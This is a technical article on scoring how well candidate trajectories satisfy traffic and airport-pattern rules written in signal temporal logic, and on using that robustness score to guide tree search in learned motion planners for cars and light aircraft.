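# Signal temporal logic robustness as a search heuristic for rule-following in learned motion planners

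## Learned motion planners and rules written as formulas

A motion planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle that chooses its next trajectory. It takes the vehicle's position and speed, the recent movements of nearby traffic and a goal, and returns a path for the next several seconds, which a lower-level controller follows. Traditionally, engineers build planners by hand as a collection of rules and cost functions. These planners adapt poorly to traffic that their designers did not foresee, and *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as the reason for the turn towards learning. A learned planner chooses trajectories using a model trained on data, mostly recordings of human drivers or pilots.

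A motion planner trained on recordings copies the behaviour in them, including the lapses, and has no built-in way for an engineer to impose a rule. One remedy is to leave the planner unchanged and search over the trajectories it proposes. An engineer writes the rule as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what real-valued quantities, such as speed or distance, must do over time. For each candidate trajectory, a program computes the formula's robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory follows the rule and negative if it breaks the rule. A tree search then favours candidates with higher robustness. *Follow The Rules* (Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to light aircraft at an airport without a control tower. The US aviation authority sets a standard traffic pattern for such airports, but nobody enforces it, and pilots fly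 it in their own ways.

### How imitation learning trains a planner

Imitation learning trains a policy, a function from states to actions, to reproduce the actions of demonstrators. The training data are recorded pairs of a state and the action that the human took in it. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), engineers use it when demonstrations exist and when a reward is hard to write down or learning by trial and error would be unsafe. Driving and flying fit these conditions fairly well.

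The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The network receives a recorded situation and predicts what the human did next, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Aloor and colleagues train the supervised part of the aircraft planner this way. Their network takes 11 seconds of past flight and predicts the next 20, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted path and the recorded one.

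Adversarial imitation trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded human behaviour from the policy's output. The policy learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as human.

Both versions reward resemblance. If the demonstrators keep a rule, the policy will tend to keep it as well, but only as a by-product.

### Why demonstrations do not teach rules reliably

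*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) scored how well drivers followed two rules in the Waymo Open Motion dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic from six American cities. The speed score was the limit divided by the actual speed, capped at 1. Drivers kept strictly to the limit in a little over 60% of cases, and hardly any scores fell below 0.75, so few drivers went more than a third over the limit. These figures describe free-flowing traffic, because the study left out vehicles moving at less than 80% of the limit when it scored speed. Just over half of drivers kept the full safety distance, defined as a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead. That gap is a recommended practice in the United States and is stricter than what many drivers would call safe.

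*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) provides a second count. It translates parts of the German traffic code into logical formulas and checks them against recordings of dense merging traffic. Drivers lacked a safe distance to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German scene and about 4% in the Chinese scene. In both countries, roughly one in four lane changes came too close to the vehicle behind. An earlier study found far fewer violations of the distance rule. Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference to including the driver's reaction time in their calculation. The rate depends considerably on how the rule is written, so neither study gives a single measure of how law-abiding drivers are. Both show, however, that such recordings expose a planner to many violations during training.

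A planner trained on human driving will reproduce drivers' rule violations at roughly the rate they occur. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), makes this point about models that predict other drivers. Since people stop at red lights nearly every time, a model trained on their driving predicts stopping. By the same logic, a planner trained on Waymo drivers should be very good at stopping at red lights and mediocre at keeping a safe following distance.

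Some deviations from the rules, however, are reasonable. Bogdoll and colleagues themselves describe drivers who bend a rule slightly to keep traffic moving, and they want automated vehicles to know about such flexibility. The scoring method in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) goes further. It cancels the penalty for a rule violation if the human expert committed the same violation in the same scene, on the ground that the context probably justified it. *CodeWAM* (2026) still reports results under a version of this filter. But recordings have no labels to distinguish a driver who crossed a line to pass a stalled lorry from one who crossed it while looking at a phone, so imitation copies both violations and the filter excuses both.

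Even perfect demonstrations don't state the rule being followed, and many different rules fit the same actions. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) warns that a network may rely on a cue that correlates with good driving but doesn't cause it. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) reports that the imitation target alone is too weak to tie the planner's decisions to the surroundings, and that the results include collisions and departures from the drivable area. Demonstrations are also often noisy or incomplete, according to Aloor and colleagues, who say that policies trained purely on them often fail to extract the rules behind the experts' behaviour.

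Finally, rules can change after the training data is recorded. If a city lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, a planner trained on earlier recordings learns the old limit. The operator then has to collect new demonstrations and retrain the planner, or find a way to give it the new limit directly.

### Two rules in signal temporal logic

STL formulas describe signals, which are sequences of states with their times, such as a car's position and speed at every tenth of a second. The smallest part of a formula is the predicate, an inequality on the state that is true or false at a given instant. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write it as μ(x) > c, where μ is a function that maps the state x to a number and c is a constant. The other inequalities can be derived from this one. For example, "speed is at most 50" is the predicate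 v ≤ 50.

A traffic rule usually covers more than an instant. "Always stay at or below 50 km/h" becomes

□(v ≤ 50)

where the box means "always". The second example is a rule about order: "eventually enter region 1, then region 2, then region 3". Let r₁ stand for "the vehicle is inside region 1", and likewise r₂ and r₃. If region 1 is a circle, r₁ is a predicate on the distance to its centre; if it is a rectangle, r₁ joins four inequalities with "and". The rule is then

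◇(r₁ ∧ ◇(r₂ ∧ ◇r₃))

The diamond means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula reads from the outside in: the vehicle is in region 1 at some moment, later in region 2, and later still in region 3. Aloor and colleagues use almost exactly this formula for landing, with the three legs of the airport traffic pattern as the regions. They put a box in front of the last region, ◇□r₃, so the aircraft has to reach the final leg and remain there until the trajectory ends.

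The full set of operators is small. In the table, φ and ψ stand for formulas of any length, and t is the time at which the formula is evaluated.

| Symbol | Name | Holds at time t if |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not | φ is false at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | and | both are true at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | or | at least one is true at t |
| φ ⇒ ψ | implies | φ is false at t, or ψ is true at t |
| □[a,b] φ | always | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b |
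| ◇[a,b] φ | eventually | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | until | ψ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b, and φ is true from t up to and including that moment |

The brackets hold a time interval, measured from the moment of evaluation. For example, ◇[0,60] r₁ means that the vehicle must reach region 1 within the next 60 seconds. An operator without brackets covers the whole signal. Operators can be nested, so ◇□[0,5] r₁ means that at some point the vehicle enters region 1 and stays there for five seconds.

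"Until" is useful when order matters strictly. The formula for the three regions allows a vehicle to visit region 2 first, go back to region 1, and then visit 2 and 3. If that detour is unacceptable, the engineer adds (¬r₂) U r₁, which requires the vehicle to stay out of region 2 until it is in region 1. "Implies" expresses rules that apply only in certain situations. Esterle and colleagues write all their traffic rules in the form □(premise ⇒ conclusion), for example "always, if the car is changing lanes, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind".

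Writing a traffic rule as a formula means settling details that legal prose can leave open. German law requires a gap large enough to stop in even if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but a formula must define "large enough" numerically. Bogdoll and colleagues chose the distance traveled in three seconds. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks a language model's driving decisions, computes the distance from the speeds of both vehicles and a reaction time. A planner that follows one of these rules may break the other.

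Esterle and colleagues wrote their formulas in linear temporal logic, which predates STL and has similar operators but works on statements that are either true or false at each step. Because STL uses the underlying quantities, it can also measure how close a speeding car is to compliance, so a car at 51 km/h scores better than one at 80 km/h.

### Plain Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method that grows a tree of simulated futures from the vehicle's present state. Each branch is an action. In the aircraft case, an action is a motion primitive, which is a short, ready-made manoeuvre such as "turn 45 degrees while descending", and the planner joins several of these into a trajectory. Even a few choices at each step quickly produce too many futures to simulate in the available time, so MCTS spends more simulations on promising branches.

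Every simulation has four steps. In selection, the search starts at the root and repeatedly follows the action with the best score until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. In expansion, it adds that state and uses the learned planner to estimate how likely each action is there. In evaluation, it gives the new state a value, either from a second trained model or from a simpler estimate. For this, Aloor and colleagues use a map of how often aircraft in their data passed through each part of the airspace. In the last step, backing up, the search uses the new state's value to update the statistics of every action on the path back to the root.

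The score that governs selection, without any rule in it, is

Q(s,a) + c₁ · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a state and a is an action available in it. Q(s,a) is the average value of all simulations that took action a in state s, and it starts at 0. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the learned planner gives the action before any search. N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s,a) counts how often the search took action a there, and c₁ is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for actions that have a high prior but that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as N(s,a) grows, so in the long run Q mostly determines which action the search chooses.

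In a made-up example, c₁ = 1 and a state has 100 visits, so the square root is 10. Manoeuvre A has a prior of 0.6, an average value of 0.5 and 79 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 6/80, or 0.575. Manoeuvre B has a prior of 0.1, the same average value and 3 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 1/4, or 0.75. Manoeuvre C has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, so its score is 0 + 0.1/1, or 0.1. The search tries B next because B has the highest score. If C stayed unvisited, its score would not reach 0.5 until the state had about 2,500 visits.

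When the time budget runs out, Aloor and colleagues' planner samples an action with probability proportional to its visit count N(s,a) at the root. The aircraft flies that manoeuvre, and the search begins again from the new state.

No term in this score depends on a rule. The prior comes from the demonstrations, and so does the value if it is based on a map of where demonstrators usually flew. If C is the only manoeuvre that follows the traffic pattern, but pilots in the data seldom flew it, plain search will tend to choose the manoeuvres they flew more often.

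### Where a rule can act

Most of the work that combined STL with learning from demonstrations before *Follow The Rules* put the rule into the training loss, the quantity that training makes small, as Aloor and colleagues note. Leung and colleagues wrote a toolbox that expresses the robustness of any STL formula in the same computational form as a neural network, so that standard software can work out how a small change in the trajectory, or in the network's weights, would change the robustness. Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used it to train a controller on the loss

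L = L_STL + γ · L_imit

where the first part penalises violations of the formula, the second penalises departures from human demonstrations, and γ sets the balance. Their test was a simulated car-like robot that had to slow down and linger in one region, then drive to a goal, while avoiding an obstacle. With γ = 0, so with the rule alone, the controller always passed the obstacle on the right and missed the first region whenever it lay to the left. With 32 demonstrations and γ = 1.4 it did best. The two sources of guidance helped each other, at least on this one task.

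Leung and Pavone write that after training "there are no guarantees that the resulting controller will produce satisfying trajectories" for all starting states and environments. They had already searched for starting points where the controller failed and retrained on them. This improved the controller but did not provide a guarantee, because checking a neural network against a temporal formula for every possible input remains hard. They therefore added a run-time method that adjusts part of the network whenever it predicts a violation. Work on the training approach has continued. *Hydra-MDP++* trains a planner on both human driving and rule scores from a simulator, and *GradSTL* (2025) is a more recent tool for learning with STL. But when a rule changes, the engineer has to train again. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) let a network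 infer the demonstrators' task as an STL formula that a person can then edit, but they still have to retrain the policy after each edit.

A hard constraint acts later, while the vehicle plans, and removes any option that violates it. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that looks up the regulations for the current scene and disables overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone. In planners that compute a trajectory by optimisation, a minimum following distance can be written as an inequality that every solution must satisfy. This is the strictest treatment, but it has two drawbacks. Leung and Pavone point out that exact optimisation under STL constraints scales badly with the length of the trajectory and the complexity of the formula. The planner also has no options left when every available one breaks some rule.

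Another option is to leave the planner unchanged and check its finished plan. Manas and colleagues report that many systems now include a monitor that evaluates formulas such as "always stay within the speed limit" on the planned trajectory. If it finds a violation, it rejects the plan or activates a safety supervisor. *SanDRA* similarly puts formalised traffic rules in a separate verification step rather than in the language model's prompt, where the model might misread them. But a check can only reject a plan, so something else has to supply a better one. If the planner keeps proposing plans with the same violation, the fallback may be emergency braking.

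Aloor and colleagues add a third term, computed from robustness, to the two in the selection score above, so that branches that follow the rule receive more simulations. The learned planner's weights stay the same, and an engineer can change the formula between searches. But the term is only a heuristic, so a branch that breaks the rule stays in the tree, and the vehicle may still take it if its prior and value are high enough.

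## How a robustness value is computed and what it measures

A program computes robustness from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. It gives each predicate a number at every moment of the trajectory, then combines those numbers operator by operator until one remains. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) set out the method for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler gave the STL version in 2010, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses their definition. This standard measure is also called space robustness because it measures distances in the signal's values rather than in time. Many temporal logic planners optimise it, according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder,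 Kiltz and colleagues, 2026).

### The recursive definition

Let ρ(φ, t) stand for the robustness of formula φ at time t on a given trajectory.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) > c | μ(x) − c, with the state x at time t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ⇒ ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
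| □[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of min( ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ ) |

A predicate's value is its margin, the amount by which the inequality holds or fails. For "speed is at most 50", the margin is 50 − v, where v is the speed. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' values because every part must hold, and "always" does the same across moments in time. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because only one part or moment needs to hold. The robustness of a whole trajectory is the formula's value at the first moment.

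Suppose a car's speed is 48, 49, 53 and 47 km/h at four successive readings. Under the rule "always at most 50 km/h", the margins are 2, 1, −3 and 3. The robustness is the smallest margin, −3, which means that the car breaks the rule and its worst excess is 3 km/h. Suppose a second rule is "always at least 20 metres behind the car ahead", and the gaps are 30, 26, 22 and 25 metres. The margins are 10, 6, 2 and 5, so this rule's robustness is 2. Joining the two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their scores, −3. If the third speed had been 49 km/h, the speed rule and the combined rule would both score 1.

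Nested formulas work the same way. For example, ◇(r₁ ∧ ◇r₂) means "eventually enter region 1, then region 2". Each region's margin is the aircraft's distance from the boundary in metres, positive inside the region and negative outside. An aircraft that flies the regions in the wrong order might have margins of −40, −10, 20 and 5 for region 1 and 15, 10, −20 and −50 for region 2 at four successive time steps.

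1. The inner part, ◇r₂, takes at each moment the best margin for region 2 from then on: 15, 10, −20, −50.
2. The "and" takes the smaller of this and the margin for region 1: −40, −10, −20, −50.
3. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of the four, −10.

The aircraft visited both regions but violated the formula. The robustness value of −10 comes from the second moment, when the aircraft was inside region 2 and 10 metres outside region 1. It would have satisfied the formula if it had been just over 10 metres closer to region 1 at that moment while still inside region 2.

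"Until" combines both operations. An example is the rule "stay at or below 30 km/h until past the school", where the school zone ends at the 100-metre mark. The car's speeds are 28, 29, 27 and 45, so the speed margins are 2, 1, 3 and −15. Its positions are 40, 71, 103 and 143 metres, so the margins for being past the school are −60, −29, 3 and 43. At each time step, the program takes the smaller of the current position margin and the lowest speed margin so far. This gives −60, −29, 1 and −15, and the robustness is the largest of these, 1. The car's acceleration to 45 doesn't lower the robustness because the car had already passed the school.

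Definitions of "until" differ in whether φ must hold at the end points. The definition in the table requires φ to hold up to and including the moment when ψ becomes true. Müller and colleagues require it only until just before that moment, and Fainekos and Pappas also leave out the starting moment. All three definitions give 1 for the school example, but their results can differ when φ fails exactly at an end point.

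### Soundness and the case of zero

Soundness is the property that the sign of the robustness correctly reports whether the formula holds. Fainekos and Pappas prove it in this form:

- If the robustness is positive, the formula holds. If it is negative, the formula is broken.
- If the formula holds, the robustness is zero or positive. If the formula is broken, the robustness is zero or negative.

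The proof follows the definition. A predicate with a positive margin is true by construction. Negation flips the sign, so if a formula is true and its value is positive, its negation has a negative value. "And" takes the minimum of two values, which is positive only if both are, and "or" takes the maximum, which is positive if at least one is.

A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether a formula holds. The predicates "v ≤ 50" and "v < 50" have the same margin, 50 − v, so at 50 km/h both have a robustness of zero, yet the first is true and the second is false. Müller and colleagues state that robustness is above zero exactly when the formula holds, which is slightly too strong. Their predicates are strict inequalities, so "not (v > 50)" holds at 50 km/h with a robustness of zero. Exact zeros are rare in recorded data but common in planned trajectories, because a planner that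 caps its speed at the limit produces them constantly. An engineer can avoid this by setting the cap at 49.5 km/h.

### Robustness as a margin against disturbance

A positive robustness also says how much disturbance the trajectory can absorb. Suppose wind, steering error or a poor sensor turns the planned trajectory x into a different one, x′, and the two never differ by more than ε at any moment. Suppose also that each predicate changes by no more than the state does:

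|μ(x′) − μ(x)| ≤ |x′ − x|

If a disturbance changes every predicate's margin by at most ε, it changes the robustness of the whole formula by at most ε, however many operators the formula contains. "Not" only flips the sign of a number, so the size of the change stays the same. "And" and "always" take the minimum of a list of numbers. If each number changes by at most ε, the minimum can't fall by more than ε, because no number started below the old minimum. It can't rise by more than ε, because the number that used to be smallest rose by at most ε. The same reasoning applies to the maximum. If the original robustness was greater than ε, it therefore stays positive, and by soundness the disturbed trajectory satisfies the formula.

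A car with speeds of 48, 49, 49 and 47 km/h has a robustness of 1 under the 50 km/h limit, so it still obeys the limit if each speed is off by less than 1 km/h. A robustness of −3 means that the car breaks the limit and that changing each speed by less than 3 km/h will not correct the violation.

Fainekos and Pappas reach the same result through geometry. They define the true margin of a trajectory as its distance from the nearest trajectory on which the formula has the opposite truth value. This distance is usually too hard to compute, but they prove that the recursively computed robustness never exceeds it in size. The computed robustness can be much smaller than the true margin. In one of their examples, the signal stays at 0 and the formula requires it always to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move anywhere between −2 and 2, so the true margin is 2, but each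 half of the "or" has a margin of 1, so the computed robustness is 1. In a more extreme example, the formula is "always at least 0 or at most 0". No signal can violate it, yet a signal at 0 has a robustness of 0. The difference comes from "or", "eventually" and "until". They prove that the computed robustness equals the true margin for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to predicates. Speed limits and minimum gaps can be written this way.

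Their version meets the condition on predicates automatically, because they define a predicate's number as the distance to the boundary of the region where the predicate is true. STL allows any function of the state, so it may not meet the condition. For example, the three-second gap that Bogdoll and colleagues used to score drivers can be written as "gap minus 3 times speed is at least 0", with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. A speed error of 1 m/s changes this margin by 3 metres, so a robustness of 2 covers a speed error of only about 0.67 m/s, even if the gap measurement is perfect.

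A planner checks a trajectory only at sampled moments, so the car could exceed the speed limit between two of them. Fainekos and Pappas work out when a check on samples is enough to show that a rule holds in continuous time. The main requirement is that the signal cannot change more between samples than the robustness allows. If a car's speed can change by at most 3 m/s each second and the planner samples every tenth of a second, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, and the speed can be at most 0.54 km/h higher than at that sample. A robustness of 1 km/h at the samples is therefore enough to show that the car stays under the limit between them.

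Robustness measures tolerance to disturbances in a signal's values. An aircraft that flies the planned path exactly but five seconds late may be hundreds of metres from its planned position at every moment, in which case a robustness of 50 metres does not guarantee that the flight still satisfies the specification.

### Trajectories that the score fails to separate

To guide a search, robustness must be higher for better trajectories as well as have the correct sign. Taking the minimum often prevents better trajectories from scoring higher.

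Robustness does not reflect how long the car speeds. The car with speeds of 48, 49, 53 and 47 scores −3, and so does a car that drives at 53 throughout. A search that ranks trajectories by robustness alone therefore does not favor the brief violation, and in a tree search the choice between the two depends on the prior and the value. Worse, once a branch contains one reading of 53, later readings up to 53 do not lower its score, so slowing down again does not improve it.

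Halder and colleagues show the same tie in road traffic, using a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The car returns to the lane afterwards on one trajectory but not on the other. It leaves the lane by the same maximum distance on both, so the two trajectories have equal robustness under the rule "always stay in the lane", although most people would call them different manoeuvres.

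Adding up the violations instead of taking the worst one can change which trajectory ranks higher. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated driving, defines both versions for the clearance to other vehicles and notes this effect. Suppose one car comes 3 metres too close at a single reading and another comes 1 metre too close at ten readings. The second car ranks higher by worst violation (1 against 3), but the first ranks higher by sum (3 against 10). Neither ranking is wrong in general, but an engineer who writes "always" and uses the standard robustness gets the worst-case version, perhaps without noticing.

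The minimum also stays the same when any part other than the worst one improves, an effect known as masking. Suppose a trajectory breaks the speed rule by 3 and the gap rule by 2, so the pair scores −3. Another trajectory has the same speeds but keeps 5 metres more than the required gap. It repairs one of the two violations but also scores −3, so the search gets no signal of the improvement. With ten rules in one conjunction, the search could repair nine violations without improving the score.

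Implications have a version of this problem. The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). Suppose the rule is "whenever the gap is below 20 metres, the speed is at most 30". At a gap of 60 metres and a speed of 50, the two numbers are 40 and −20, so the robustness is 40. A positive score is correct, because the rule doesn't apply at that distance. But the score doesn't show whether the car would comply if the rule did apply, and a search can raise it by keeping further away from situations the rule covers. Müller and colleagues encountered this problem with rules for ships, which require a manoeuvre only if another vessel is on a collision course. They switched to a variant that computes separate numbers for the premise and the conclusion. This restores the missing information but produces two numbers, while a search score needs to be a single number.

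Robustness values also depend on the choice of units, because the minimum compares metres directly with kilometres per hour. Suppose trajectory A exceeds the speed limit by 3 km/h but keeps its distance, while trajectory B keeps to the limit but comes 2 metres too close. With speed in km/h, A scores −3 and B scores −2, so the search ranks B higher. With speed in m/s, A scores −0.83 and B still scores −2, so the search ranks A higher. Changing units doesn't affect soundness, so the signs are correct in both cases, but it can change the ranking of violations.

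Researchers in falsification call this the scale problem. Falsification tests a system by searching for inputs that make it break its specification, usually by lowering the robustness step by step until it turns negative. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the robustness is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and 5 km/h, these are 1,000 and −15, so the robustness is 1,000. The speed could change by hundreds of km/h without affecting that score, so the search gets no guidance about speed until the engine is almost at the threshold. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would turn the 1,000 into 60,000. A planner has the same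 difficulty when it tries to raise the robustness.

Sometimes a predicate gives the same value to violations of different severity. Chang and colleagues measure departures from the drivable area by how much of the car's footprint lies outside it. Once a car with a footprint of 9 square metres is completely off the road, this value stays at 9 whether the car is 1 metre or 50 metres away. They therefore add the square of the distance, which gives 10 at 1 metre and 2,509 at 50 metres. A search can then use the difference to guide the car back to the road.

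### Time robustness

One group of alternatives measures time instead of distance. For a predicate at time t, time robustness counts how many steps the predicate keeps its current truth value. The count is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. Left time robustness counts forwards from t, and right time robustness counts backwards. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) sets out the rules for combining these values, which are the same as those for distance, including the rule for "until".

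A time robustness value is a permitted shift in time. In an example from *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023), predicate p has a right time robustness of 2 and predicate q has 1, so "p or q" has 2, the larger of the two. Events can happen up to two steps later than planned, and the formula is still guaranteed to hold at the moment being evaluated. Space robustness does not provide this protection against delay.

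Time robustness also separates some violations by duration. In a trajectory of ten readings, three consecutive readings over the limit give a left time robustness of −2, and ten give −9. But the size of the violation no longer counts, so ten readings at 51 km/h score the same as ten at 90. A violation that lasts a single reading scores zero under the discrete definition that Halder and colleagues tabulate, so it can't be identified by a negative sign. Masking also remains, because time robustness still takes a minimum. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example in which a signal completes one subtask and breaks another, and the broken one determines the whole score. Halder and colleagues account for size again by combining distance and duration inside each predicate.

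### Smooth approximations and averages

The minimum has kinks where one part takes over from another as the worst, and these are awkward for optimisers that follow gradients. Many authors therefore replace it with a smooth function. A common choice for n numbers is

−(1/k) · ln( e^(−kρ₁) + … + e^(−kρₙ) )

where k sets how sharp the approximation is. Every part now has some influence on the result, so improving any of them raises the score a little. As k grows, the function approaches the true minimum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) proves that its own smooth measure approaches the exact robustness in the same way as its parameters grow, and compares trajectories at settings of 2 and 10.

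Smoothing can give the score the wrong sign, because the formula above can fall below the true minimum by as much as ln(n)/k for n readings. If a trajectory has 200 readings, all 5 km/h below the limit, and k is 1, the score is 5 − 5.3, or about −0.3, even though the trajectory is legal. A larger k shrinks the error but brings masking back. Tree search also has less to gain from smoothness than gradient methods do, since it only compares finished scores. Halder and colleagues note that sampling-based planners can handle any robustness measure.

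Averaging addresses masking more directly. If any part of a conjunction is broken, the measure in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) takes the arithmetic mean over all parts, counting the satisfied ones as zero. If every part holds, it adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. "Always" is computed the same way, but over moments in time. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends averaging to continuous time.

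The table applies three measures to the earlier examples. The smooth minimum uses k = 1.

| Trajectory | Exact minimum | Smooth minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds 48, 49, 53, 47 | −3 | −3.03 | −0.75 |
| Speed 53 at all four readings | −3 | −4.39 | −3 |
| Speed rule −3, gap rule −2 | −3 | −3.31 | −2.5 |
| Speed rule −3, gap rule +5 | −3 | −3.00 | −1.5 |

The averages separate both pairs clearly and keep the sign, so a conjunction with any violation stays negative, but they lose the margin property. If two parts hold by 0.1 and 0.9, the geometric mean gives about 0.45, yet a disturbance of 0.2 can break the formula. The exact minimum is 0.1, which is below the size of that disturbance.

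Averages also dilute severe violations. Suppose a car's speed is read 100 times. One reading at 20 km/h over the limit gives an average of −0.2 if the rest are exactly at the limit, while 50 readings at 1 km/h over give −0.5. A search that maximizes the average therefore ranks the short burst of serious speeding as better. This dilution is harder to defend when the average is taken across rules. Halder and colleagues apply a related measure, the power mean, to one rule broken by 100 and another kept by 0.1. They argue that the result, −50, badly understates the violation and obscures which rule caused it.

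*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) gives the name "shadow-lifting" to the property that the averages achieve. A measure has this property if, when all parts of a conjunction have the same nonzero score, raising any one of them raises the total. The arithmetic-geometric mean has it, but the minimum does not, because the unchanged parts still determine the total. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares measures and lists three with the property and three without.

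The 2020 paper proves that a measure with shadow-lifting can't be associative, so the score depends on how the engineer groups the rules. With a plain average, three rules scoring −3, −3 and −12 give −6 together. If the engineer brackets the first two, they give −3, and averaging that with −12 gives −7.5, even though the two formulas are logically equivalent. The paper also warns that the arithmetic-geometric mean can reward partial progress too much, which in complex tasks leads a learner into local optima where it stops improving.

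*STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further and gives up exact soundness. Its measure always lies between the smallest and largest of the values it combines, has the shadow-lifting property and satisfies only a weaker, aggregate form of soundness. The paper argues that soundness is irrelevant when robustness serves as a reward, since learning will eventually produce the desired behaviour whether its score is positive or negative. That is reasonable for a search heuristic, which only has to rank options. The argument fails if another component depends on the sign, such as a monitor that rejects any plan with negative robustness. A planner could search with one measure and check the result with the exact one.

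### Normalisation

The usual way to fix the scale problem is to divide each margin by a reference amount before combining them. With references of 10 km/h and 10 metres, a 3 km/h excess becomes −0.3 and a 2-metre shortfall becomes −0.2. Switching from km/h to m/s no longer changes the result, because the reference is converted too. Dividing by a positive number preserves every sign, so the measure stays sound.

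But the result is no longer in km/h or metres, and the engineer has to judge how bad each violation is when choosing the references. If the engineer chooses 4 metres for the gap, the shortfall becomes −0.5 and now counts as worse than the speeding. Measurement can't determine which reference is right. Normalisation also doesn't prevent masking, because the worst part still determines the minimum.

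Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed way of combining robustness values avoids the scale problem, and they point out that replacing "or" and "and" with addition and multiplication does not. Their program instead keeps the values separate and treats the choice between the two halves of a formula as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round it picks one half, tries to lower only that half's robustness, and records the gain relative to the scale of that half's earlier values. Halves that yield good progress get more attempts. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results, and on benchmarks with little scale trouble the method still beat Breach, an established falsification tool.

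The method covers only formulas of the form "always (A and B)" or "always (A or B)", and it doesn't transfer easily to planning. A tester trying to violate "A and B" can concentrate on whichever half fails first, but a planner has to satisfy both at once, and its search needs a single score for each trajectory.

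## Robustness as a guide in tree search

Aloor and colleagues steer Monte Carlo tree search with the score

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c₁ · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) + c₂ · H(s,a)

The first two terms are the average value and the prior bonus of plain search. In the third term, H(s,a) is the average robustness of the simulated trajectories that took action a in state s. The constant c₂ sets how much weight the rule gets, and setting it to 0 gives plain search.

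### The algorithm step by step

The planner chooses one manoeuvre at a time from a library of 30 motion primitives, each lasting 20 seconds. For each choice, it starts a new tree rooted at the aircraft's current state and runs simulations until it reaches its time limit. Each simulation works as follows.

1. From the root, the search takes the primitive with the highest score U and computes the resulting state with a simple flight model that ignores wind. It repeats this until it arrives at a state that is not yet in the tree.
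2. At each step, the program computes the robustness of the trajectory up to that point. Each result replaces the one before, so the simulation ends with a single number h, the robustness of the whole path down to the new state.
3. The search adds the new state to the tree and sets Q, H and N to 0 for its 30 actions. The learned policy supplies their priors: the program matches the path that its network predicts against the primitives by a weighted distance between points.
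4. The new state gets a value v from the map of recorded traffic. If the state lies in a goal region, v is instead 1 for the intended goal and 0 for any other.
5. The search passes v and h back up to the root. For every action on the path, N rises by one, v enters the average Q, and h enters the average H.

When time runs out, the planner samples a primitive with probability proportional to its visit count at the root, as in plain search. It repeats this process until the aircraft reaches its goal or the step limit.

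Every action on a path receives the same h, so the h for an early turn depends on everything the simulated aircraft does afterwards. This suits a rule about order, such as flying the legs of the traffic pattern in sequence. The first leg does not satisfy the rule by itself, and only a simulation that includes the other legs can show that it was the right start.

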